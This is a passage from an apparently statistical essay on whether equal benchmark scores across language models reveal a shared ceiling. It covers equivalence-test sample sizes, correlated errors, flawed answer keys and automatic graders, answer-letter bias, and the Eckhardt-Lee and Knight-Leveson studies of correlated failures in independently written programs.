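Here m is the margin and d is the share of items that exactly one of the two models misses, which is 0.24 for A and B. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for tests at the 5% level, and z₂ depends on how often the test should succeed when the models really are equal. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, sets z₂ to 0.84 for an 80% success rate. With that value, a margin of 2 points would require about 3,710 items.

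The estimate of 3,710 items is too low. With that many, two equal models would pass only about 60% of the time. When the true difference is zero, chance can push the observed difference past the limit in either direction, so the permitted 20% failure rate has to be split into 10% for each. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience paper that uses the same kind of test, makes this adjustment. Splitting the rate raises z₂ to 1.28 and the requirement to about 5,140 items, ten times the size of the invented test. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many items, more than 20,000. Showing that all four models are equivalent would take an even larger test, because all six pairs have to pass.

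Published claims of equality rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which takes less memory to run, performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. He also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of these, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different items right.

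### Rare joint failures

The all-wrong rate is uncertain because it depends on few items. All four models miss the same 20 of the 500 items, or 4%. The exact 95% binomial interval is about 2.5% to 6.1%, or 12 to 31 items on a test of this size. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 20 or more such items would turn up only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, 20 or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time.

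This rules out independent failures, which would produce an all-wrong rate of 0.16%, but it doesn't show how the failures are linked. The account with 100 troublesome items predicts about 13 all-wrong items and Chen's mechanism predicts about 30, and both numbers fall within the interval.

If there were instead no items that all four models got wrong, the upper end of the 95% interval would be 0.74%, more than four times the rate under independence. Even if the models failed independently, a 500-item test would have no all-wrong items about 45% of the time. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that models never fail together. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.16% would take about 1,870 items without a single joint failure.

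### Ten models from three families

Adding models to a comparison can make a ceiling look better established than it is. Suppose ten models from three developers all score about 80%. Models in the same family have much in common, so a second model from a family partly repeats the evidence from the first.

Turkel and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in ability among 13 models came from differences between four families: Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM. They fitted an item response model, which predicts whether a model passes a task from the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Differences between families accounted for 79% of the variance, with an interval of 71% to 87%, and differences between versions within a family accounted for the rest. The family share was still 76% when they left families out of the analysis, so building them in does not explain the high figure. The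 share fell to 25% when they assigned the family labels at random.

If the abilities of two models have a correlation of roughly 0.79 within a family and zero across families, ten models from families of four, three and three give as precise an average as about 3.5 unrelated models. The exact number will vary with the benchmark and the families, but it is much closer to three than to ten.

The top five models in OpenGameEval are three Gemini models and two Claude models, and the two families' nearly equal scores are a coincidence. The best GPT model scored 47.3%, and the best GLM model scored 42.9%.

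### Repeated runs

The intervals above allow for luck in which questions appear on the test, but a model's answers can also change from one run to the next. Most chatbots pick each word partly at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but Kübler and colleagues explain that answers may still vary with the hardware or with the other requests the computer is handling. Rounding error causes this remaining variation. They cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models' accuracy varied by up to 9% under changes that should have had no effect.

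Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the marks. This reduces the variance from answers that change between runs, but not the variance from the choice of questions. The variance of A's marks is 0.16 per item. Suppose that 0.06 of this comes from changes between runs and 0.10 from differences between questions. Four runs would narrow the 95% interval from ±3.5 points to ±3.0, and no number of runs could bring it below ±2.8. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

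Answers that change between runs matter even more for error profiles. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one set and 8 of the same 18 on a retest, but its verdict changed on 7 of them. Two copies of the same model, each run once, could therefore get nearly equal scores while missing different questions.

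Turkel and colleagues could separate real differences from this kind of noise because each model attempted every task 16 times. They counted a task as solved if a model passed it in most of its attempts. Of the 84 tasks, 58 were solved by at least one of the top five models and 27 by all five. In simulations of five identical models with the same average success rate on each task, the typical numbers were 47 and 37, so the top models differed in which tasks they solved by more than chance would explain.

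### Selected models and selected tasks

Companies often test many versions of a model and publish results for the best one. This raises the published scores and brings them closer together. Suppose four companies each test 20 versions on the same 500 items, every version has a true score of 80%, and any two versions' errors correlate at 0.25. If each company published the score of a version picked at random, the highest and lowest of the four scores would be about 3.2 points apart on average. If each published its best score instead, the four would average about 83%, and the gap would be roughly half as large.

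Selecting tasks can have a similar effect. If two models' true scores differ by 4 points on each of 40 benchmarks with 500 items each, and the models disagree as often as A and B do, they will score within a point of each other on about three of the benchmarks by chance. Reporting only those three would seem to show a ceiling.

In OpenGameEval, the near-tie among the leaders depends on which tasks are averaged. The top five models span 1.1 points across all 84 main tasks, but 5.0 points on the tasks that require writing scripts, 12.5 on those that require changing the game scene, and 13.1 on a separate set of debugging tasks. Five identical models would typically span 2.0 points on the full set, so the observed scores are closer together than run-to-run noise would usually leave them. Part of the contrast is a selection effect, because Turkel and colleagues picked the five models for their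 position on the full set. But the spreads on scripts and scenes are two to three times what identical models would show, so it is hard to defend a limit at 51% as a property of these models.

### Plateaus and fitted ceilings

The word "plateau" can cover quite large differences. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29 of them. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score that the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, and they mention weak models, noise and flaws in the benchmark as possible reasons. Their index uses the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅:

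R = (s₁ − s₅)/(standard error of the difference)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Values of 0.7 or more count as high. The index measures only how tightly the scores cluster, not how far they are from a perfect score, so it can't separate saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling and acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

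They also calculate the standard error as if a test had √n items instead of n, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. On a 500-item test with scores near 80%, saturation counts as high whenever the first and fifth models are within about 7 points of each other. With all 500 items in the formula, the limit would be about 1.5 points. Using the full number of items barely changes the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% stay in the same category. Larger tests had lower saturation, as expected if some plateaus reflect a lack of precision. The leaderboards behind the index may also be incomplete or selectively reported.

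A claim that models can't pass 80% goes further than a plateau, because it covers models that nobody has tested. Researchers make such predictions by fitting a curve to the error rates of models of different sizes and extending it. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, did this for 26 models that answer questions about images. The models belong to five series from two families, InternVL and QwenVL, and have between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The curve is

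L = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

where L is the error rate, N is the size of the language part of the model, and R is the number of tokens that represent the image. As N and R grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, and the error approaches the floor e. Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve separately to each series on each of four benchmarks. For every candidate floor on a grid from 0.1% to 99.9%, they found the other values that brought the curve closest to the measured error rates, and they kept the best combination.

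The curves fit the measurements well overall, but the floors vary widely. In 12 of the 20 fits the floor is 0.1%, the lowest value the search allowed, and in the other eight it ranges from 1% to 50%. These are the results for TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning with 405 questions:

| Series | Fitted floor | 95% interval | Floor when exponents can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 0.1% | 0.1–14% | 0.1% |
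| InternVL3 | 6% | 0.1–52% | 0.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 50% | 0.1–56% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24% | 0.1–54% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL | 40% | 0.1–52% | 40% |

For four of the five series, the data are compatible with both a floor near zero and a floor above 50%, because a very slow decline looks much like a floor over the range of sizes the researchers could test. At 6.6 billion parameters, the part of the fitted error that doesn't depend on the image is 58% for InternVL2.5 and 55% for InternVL3.5. With increasing size, the InternVL2.5 curve heads towards zero and the InternVL3.5 curve towards 50%, but the InternVL2.5 curve declines so slowly that a model would have to be about 190,000 times larger to halve that part of the error.

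A narrow interval can also understate the uncertainty, because it accounts for the choice of images but not the choice of search range. On MME-RealWorld, another of the benchmarks, InternVL3.5 has a floor of 46% with an interval of 44–48%. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the limit on the exponents α and β from 10 to 3, the floor fell to 38%.

The floors also depend on the type of task. Zhao and colleagues made 40 more fits for subsets of the benchmarks. The average floor was 15.5% for reasoning and 7.3% for perception, but the median was 0.1% for both, so a minority of subsets with high floors produced the difference. When they grouped questions by scene and skill, the highest floor was 78%, for reasoning about aerial and satellite images.

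The counts of individual questions don't require extrapolation. About 18% of the questions had an average accuracy below 20% in all five series, across the model and image sizes tested. This is better evidence of a common limit than any of the fitted floors, but it comes from only two model families, and errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern.

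## Faults in the answer key, the grader and the test procedure

A larger test would narrow the error bars around the four scores of 80%, but it would not correct grading errors. The argument for a shared training cause also requires accurate grading.

Different faults leave different patterns of overlap. Suppose that A, B, C and D answer all 500 questions correctly, so that every lost mark comes from the grading:

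| Fault | Scores | Items that A and B both miss | Items that all four miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong on 100 items | 80% each | 100 | 100 |
| The grader rejects 20% of correct answers at random | About 80% each | About 20 | About 1 |
| On 100 items the grader rejects fractions, which only A and B use | 80% for A and B, 100% for C and D | 100 | 0 |

If the answer key is wrong on some items, every model that answers those items correctly is marked wrong on them. A grader that rejects answers at random gives perfect models nearly equal scores but marks them wrong on different items, which is easy to mistake for a common limit that each model reaches in its own way. If the grader favours some kinds of answer, the overlap in errors depends on how each model tends to answer.

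The effect on a score depends on two error rates. Let a be a model's true accuracy, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

observed accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

If a grader marks a fraction r of correct answers wrong and a fraction f of wrong answers correct, a perfect model scores 80% when r is 20%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would also score 80% if r were 15% and f were 35%. If r and f are the same for every model, the gap between any two models' scores is their true gap multiplied by 1 − r − f. At rates of 15% and 35%, models whose true accuracies are 10 points apart would score 5 points apart, so an unreliable grader can make models look equal when they aren't.

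Random grading errors also hide overlap between two models' mistakes, because they shrink the covariance between the models' marks. Suppose two models each truly miss 10% of the items, with an error correlation of 0.3, and the grader randomly rejects one correct answer in nine but accepts no wrong ones. Both models then score 80%. The covariance is multiplied by the square of 8/9, and the observed error correlation is only 0.13. Wrong answer keys usually create overlap instead, because models that answer those items correctly are marked wrong on the same items, even if they have nothing else in common.

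### The 17 questions that 67 models missed

A study by Chen shows that a grading fault can look convincingly like a failure shared by many models. In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all missed the same 17 (5.2%) of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model scored 83.6%. Chen took the 17 questions as evidence that even the strongest models fail together.

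The finding passed several statistical checks. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%. The prediction rose to 2.3% when the fit used each pair's own correlation, and to 2.6% when it allowed for more joint failures. The excess over the first prediction also grew with the number of models tested, from nothing with two to a factor of 2.5 with all 67. Chen found a similar excess on harder mathematics problems and on competition programming.

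In September, Chen published the results of an audit on a project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). All 17 questions turned out to be evaluation errors. Sixteen were grading defects, with reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other involved a truncated answer. The corrected count is 0 of 330, and the best model's score is 98.8%. (With no all-wrong items in 330, the exact 95% interval still allows a true rate of up to 1.1%.)

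The findings on other benchmarks changed too. At least one model now solves each question in the harder mathematics sets, the GPQA science set and competition programming. All models still miss the same one of 124 MMLU-Pro questions when they have to answer directly, but blind raters judged that question ambiguous. In June, all models had missed the same 10 of the 79 science questions that Chen asked without answer options, but most of those 10 were unanswerable in that form. Among the 54 well-posed questions, the number missed by every model is zero, but it rises to four if an answer counts as correct only when all five judges accept it, so this result depends somewhat on the grading rule.

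The June checks could not have exposed the problem because they all used the same table of marks, with a row for each model and a column for each question. A question with an unmatchable key adds a column of 67 wrong marks, and so does a sound question that no model can answer, so no calculation on the table can tell them apart. The growth with the number of models doesn't help either, because any added model would also be marked wrong on both kinds of question. According to the project page, "The signature identifies a common mode, not its cause". Chen had found a real common cause of the failures, in Reichenbach's sense, but it was in the grading.

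Apart from the correlations, the low scores were a clue to these faults. The June paper listed MATH-500 among the benchmarks that models had nearly mastered, yet no model scored above 83.6% on it. The all-wrong questions explain only part of that gap. The model with the best audited score got 326 of the 330 questions right, while in June no model had got more than 276. At least 50 of that model's marks must therefore have changed, at most 17 of them on all-wrong questions. On the other 33 or more, the original grading had accepted at least one other model's answer, so reading only the all-wrong questions would have missed most of the errors.

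Chen had already replaced one biased grader before the June paper. That grader scored each reply by the first letter it found, so it mis-scored models that write at length. The correction changed Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 points and the average model's by 5.

### Broken tasks in coding and mathematics benchmarks

Coding benchmarks usually grade a model's code by running hidden tests on it instead of using a written answer key, and a mistake in those tests has much the same effect as a wrong key. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to existing software. Pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

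An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use it.

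The audit sorted the faults into four types:

- Some tests are too strict and reject working code because it differs from the original in details that the instructions don't mention.
- Some instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce.
- Some instructions are misleading. In one task, the examples show one space at the start of a line but the tests demand two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.
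- Some tests check too little, so incomplete work passes.

The last type matters for claims about ceilings, because broken tasks would keep scores from going much above 70% only if models always failed them. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but only 482 are sound by the engineers' count, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code.

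The audit probably undercounts tasks that are too easy to pass. The engineers saw only the 286 flagged tasks, and the filter that chose them relied partly on traces of failed attempts. Even within that group, the engineers named weak tests as the main issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%.

Keys written by experts have similar problems. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist days to solve. By 11 May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

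*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's short summary of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Errors in an answer key would produce this result, since they lower the apparent maximum score without changing which models are ahead.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults on a much larger scale. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. These figures are rough, judging by a test on Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently fixed 21 issues. An earlier Claude model found 14 of the 21, and 58% of its findings matched one of the fixes. Some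 of the remaining findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise alone is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing any set of tasks that models tend to fail will raise their scores.

### A tie that depended on the grader

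Automatic graders cause trouble even when the key is right. Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems, comes with a language model called Omni-Judge that compares each final answer with the reference. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned the collection and kept 4,181 problems with exact answers. They then graded the same answers from five models twice, once with Omni-Judge and once with GPT-5 mini:

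| Model | Score with Omni-Judge | Score with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |

With Omni-Judge as the grader, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are 0.04 points apart. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, they are 5.4 points apart. The tie is a property of Omni-Judge, so the two companies' training does not explain it.

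Two mathematicians checked a sample of 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or its reference answer was at fault. Excluding such cases, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, mostly because it didn't recognise that two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6.

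Most of this is not visible in GPT-5's total. Its two scores differ by only about 44 answers, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are right, r is about 5% and f about 23%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so a model's score can stay about the same while its error profile changes substantially.

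Omni-Judge's error rates also can't be the same for every model. If they were, and r + f was below 1, a more accurate model would always score higher. But Gemini 3 Pro leads Kimi K2 Thinking by 3.1 points when GPT-5 mini grades the answers and trails it by 3.6 when Omni-Judge does.

The graders' disagreement also grows with difficulty. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter. It scored Kimi 1.5 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter but 3.9 points higher on the hardest. Researchers who found that models had similar scores on hard problems could easily attribute the similarity to the problems when the grader caused it.

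### Ambiguous questions and disagreement between annotators

Some questions have no single correct answer. Suppose that experts divide evenly between two readings of 200 of the 500 questions, and that the key records one reading at random for each. Any model that always gives a defensible answer will then miss about 100 questions and score about 80%. If four models choose between the readings independently, any two will share about 50 misses and all four will share about 12. If they all prefer the same readings, all four will miss the same 100 or so. Ambiguous questions can therefore give models similar scores whether their misses overlap moderately or completely.

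Researchers can estimate such a limit by comparing annotators with each other. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) did this for LVIS, a set of photographs in which models have to find and outline objects. Two annotators had labelled the same 5,000 images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst measured how far the two sets of labels agreed, using a version of the scale used for models, and estimated that the highest achievable score was between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100. The best models of the time were already at the upper end of this range, and they concluded that contradictory labels were limiting the models' scores.

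However, a model can score above the rate at which annotators agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes than they do, so that rate is not a strict ceiling. Suppose two annotators each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on only 68% of the questions, but a perfect model agrees with each of them on 80%.

Answer keys made by programs can impose a similar limit. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark about how fast a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. Its answer key was generated by measuring programs as they ran. Human reviewers agreed with the key on 84% of a sample for running time and 82% of a sample for memory. A model that always gave the reviewers' answers would have scored 84% and 82% on those samples.

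Other questions lack information needed to answer them. Omni-MATH included 61 problems that had come with a picture in the original contest. On 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that information was missing and asked for it. GPT-5 mini, the grader, marked all 28 replies wrong. Other capable models would probably be marked wrong on many of the same problems.

Yet a faulty item doesn't always make every model fail. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement of a November 2023 contest. GPT-5 correctly answered 22, which it could hardly have worked out without having seen the contest. Models can also learn the habits behind a wrong key. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. They had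 five people check each suspect label that they reviewed. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. In such cases, training raises a model's score by teaching it to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes.

### Random seeds, prompts and answer letters

The way researchers run a test can create patterns even if the key and the grader are sound. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for signs of shared gaps in knowledge. If some models lack a piece of knowledge, each model should tend to get the questions that require it right or wrong together. To find such groups of questions, Ali calculated the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between questions. A large eigenvalue means one pattern accounts for many of the correlations, and its eigenvector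 shows how strongly each question follows that pattern.

Ali first tested models one at a time, having each answer the same questions between 30 and 100 times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so it can't cause two questions to be answered correctly on the same passes and incorrectly on the others. Ali detected no groups of such questions in any of 12 runs when every answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a reply), but clear groups appeared when all the questions in a pass shared one seed. The largest eigenvalue for Qwen2.5-7B was then 10.0, whereas noise alone would produce at most about 2.7.

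The random numbers caused the grouping. A draw that favoured the letter B in one reply favoured it in the others too, so questions with the answer B came out right together. The number of correct answers in a pass was not unusual, because losses on other questions offset these gains. Giving all the questions in a pass the same worked examples had a similar effect. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters in the examples, and the questions again grouped by answer letter.

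Ali then compared 24 models on 500 four-option questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The first eigenvector reflected overall skill, with stronger models doing better on most questions. The second looked like a shared gap in knowledge, since some questions were answered correctly or incorrectly together more often than skill could explain.

To find the source of the pattern, Ali asked each question four times, moving the options along by one letter each time. A pattern caused by knowledge would stay with the question, while one caused by a preference for certain letters would make a question whose answer had moved from B to C behave like the questions whose answer was originally C. In the three rotated versions, the pattern's correlation was between 0.60 and 0.64 with the letter and between −0.06 and 0.16 with the question, so the apparent knowledge gap was mostly a letter preference.

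Llama-3.2-1B was largely responsible for the high second eigenvalue. It answered A in 81% of its replies and did worse than random guessing when the correct answer was under another letter. Removing it lowered the second eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, which is within the range that differences in overall skill can produce, although some weaker structure remained.

A stricter scoring rule removes much of the letter effect. Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four rotations of the answer options. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, because the correct answer appears once under each letter and the product of the probabilities of choosing the four letters can't exceed (1/4)⁴. Under this rule, the remaining excess was barely significant at the 5% level. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from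 each group of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Models may still have knowledge gaps in common despite these results. In Ali's simulations, the test detected a second skill as strong as the first more than 90% of the time, but detected a skill half as strong only about a fifth of the time. The models were also mostly small, and the ensemble answered only 500 questions. A letter preference may itself come from training, but it affects how a model guesses and isn't a limit on what the model can learn.

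Length limits can distort scores far more. When Ali allowed Qwen2.5-7B only 256 tokens per reply on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 55% of the replies were cut off and the model scored 51.0%. With 1,024 tokens it scored 90.3%. Researchers who gave several models the same tight limit could mistake its effect for a shared limit on the models' ability.

### Finding faulty items from the marks

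Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' marks to decide which items to read when there are thousands. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound item, so if a benchmark measures a single ability, the marks on any two items should correlate positively across models. An item that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is suspect, because stronger models may be losing marks on it for correct answers.

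Truong and colleagues gave experts the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks to review. On the benchmark where flagging was most accurate, 84% of the flagged items had real flaws. The flaws included ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and grading faults. In one GSM8K item, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, 93% of them because of grading faults. A low correlation with the other items doesn't prove that an item is faulty, because it may require a different skill.

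This method can't flag items that every model misses, which are the items that matter for a shared ceiling. The marks on such an item don't vary, so they have no correlation with anything. The method could not have flagged Chen's 17 questions, and it can't flag the 20 all-wrong items in the running example. It also needs far more than four models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations.

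### Auditing the four models

The marks don't show why models fail the same items, so someone has to read the items. A sound audit of a suspected ceiling has four steps.

1. Grade the saved outputs again with a different grader. This separates grading errors from changes in the models' answers. Count how many individual marks change, since the totals can stay the same while the error profiles change.
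2. Give all the all-wrong items to blind reviewers, mixed with items that the models passed. The reviewers should work out an answer, or decide that none exists, before they see the key or the models' replies. Otherwise they may defer to the key, or to several models that agree.
3. Audit a random sample of the passed items as well. Reviewing only failures can only raise the scores, and it leaves weak tests and lucky guesses undetected.
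4. Correct or remove the faulty items for every model alike, and recompute the scores and the overlap.

In the running example, regrading changes nothing, but the reviewers find that 14 of the 20 all-wrong items are faulty. Removing those items gives the following results:

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 486 |
| Items missed by each model | 100 | 86 |
| Score of each model | 80% | 82.3% |
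| Items missed by any given pair | 40 | 26 |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Items missed by all four | 20 | 6 |

If the reviewers could correct the key and all four models were right on the 14 items, each would score 82.8% on the full 500, and the error correlation would be 0.16.

The four scores are still equal because faults that affect every model equally don't break ties. Whatever caused the tie, equal scores could not reveal that 14 of each model's 100 errors were not real errors. The models' remaining errors also still overlap. If the models failed independently at their new error rate, any two would share about 15 misses instead of 26, and all four would share fewer than one on average.

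The corrected figures still depend on the items that the models passed. Suppose the reviewers check 60 of the 280 items that all four models passed and find no faults. With 95% confidence, up to 12 of the 280 could still have wrong answers marked as right. If there were 12, and all four models had answered them wrongly, the scores would fall back to 79.8% and the error correlation would rise to 0.23, undoing most of the correction. If the reviewers checked 150 items and found no faults, the upper limit would drop from 12 to 3.

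## Questions that are hard for every model

Even after the audit, any two of the four models share 26 misses, compared with about 15 if their failures were independent. Part of the excess may arise because some questions are hard for most models, which would make their errors overlap even if nothing linked the models. The task would then impose part of the limit, which would contradict the third premise of the argument for a shared training cause.

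Software engineers worked out the mathematics of shared failures in the 1980s while studying N-version programming. In this method, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. This greatly improves reliability only if the programs rarely fail on the same input. Many engineers assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

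### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the assumption that independently written programs fail independently is almost always false. The difficulty function q(x) is the share of programs that fail on input x, out of all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. For language models, it is the probability that a model produced by a given method fails item x.

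Now pick two programs at random. On any one input, the failure of the first says nothing about the second, so both fail with probability q(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(one program fails) = E[q]

P(both fail) = E[q²]

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q). Therefore

P(both fail) = (E[q])² + Var(q)

The first term is the rate under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under the same condition, which is equally likely to be A or B. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under A and 0.6 under B, so each lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected under independence.

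The same formula applies to the earlier example of 500 items, where the failure probability is 0.6 on 100 items and 0.1 on the other 400. The average of q is 0.2, and its variance is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04. This equals the squared average, so half of the overlap in errors between any two models comes from chance and half from the variation in difficulty. Dividing the variance by 0.2 × 0.8 gives an error correlation of 0.25.

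Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail together. In one hypothetical population that Eckhardt and Lee describe, 99% of the inputs cause no failures, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. A typical program fails about twice in 10,000 runs, but by the formula, two programs fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. To keep the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, a designer would need 17 programs instead of five. In any population, if more than half of the programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

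Since a variance can't be negative, two programs chosen independently from a population fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. A particular pair can still fail together less often than that, for example if the two programs fail on entirely different inputs.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Something similar could help explain why Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that stronger language models resemble each other more. If the failure probability on the 400 easier items fell from 0.1 to 0.02 and nothing else changed, the error correlation would rise from 0.25 to 0.46. The models would have become more alike only in that their remaining errors were mostly on the hard items.

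The effect appears even within one model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge ten times whether each answer in a set agreed with a reference answer. On the balanced part of their data, repeated judgments of the same item correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. Their statistical model treats the judgments as independent once each item's acceptance rate is fixed. "Difficulty" here means difficulty for a single model, including all of that model's quirks. A difficulty function always describes some population and includes whatever the members of that population have in common.

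### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

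Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a trusted reference program. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs.

On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs. The excess was 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On 704 inputs, at least three programs failed, while fewer than one such input would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

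The faults behind these failures make it harder to infer a common cause. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more programs fail on the same input only eight times, so the shared misconception produced mostly separate failures. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later reported that many joint failures came from faults with no obvious connection, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs.

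They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. But they also mention typical human misconceptions, and the programmers had all taken courses in mathematics and computer science. The experiment showed that the failures were dependent, but not whether the problem or the programmers' education was responsible.

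Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study for years. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped introduce the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that the students in the study had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

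Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had concluded only that independence failed for this one problem. Their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, although Knight and Leveson concede that at least one of those experiments may have used harder tests. The UCLA group, which got different results, had counted identical faults, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence in its papers that it had tested whether failures were independent.

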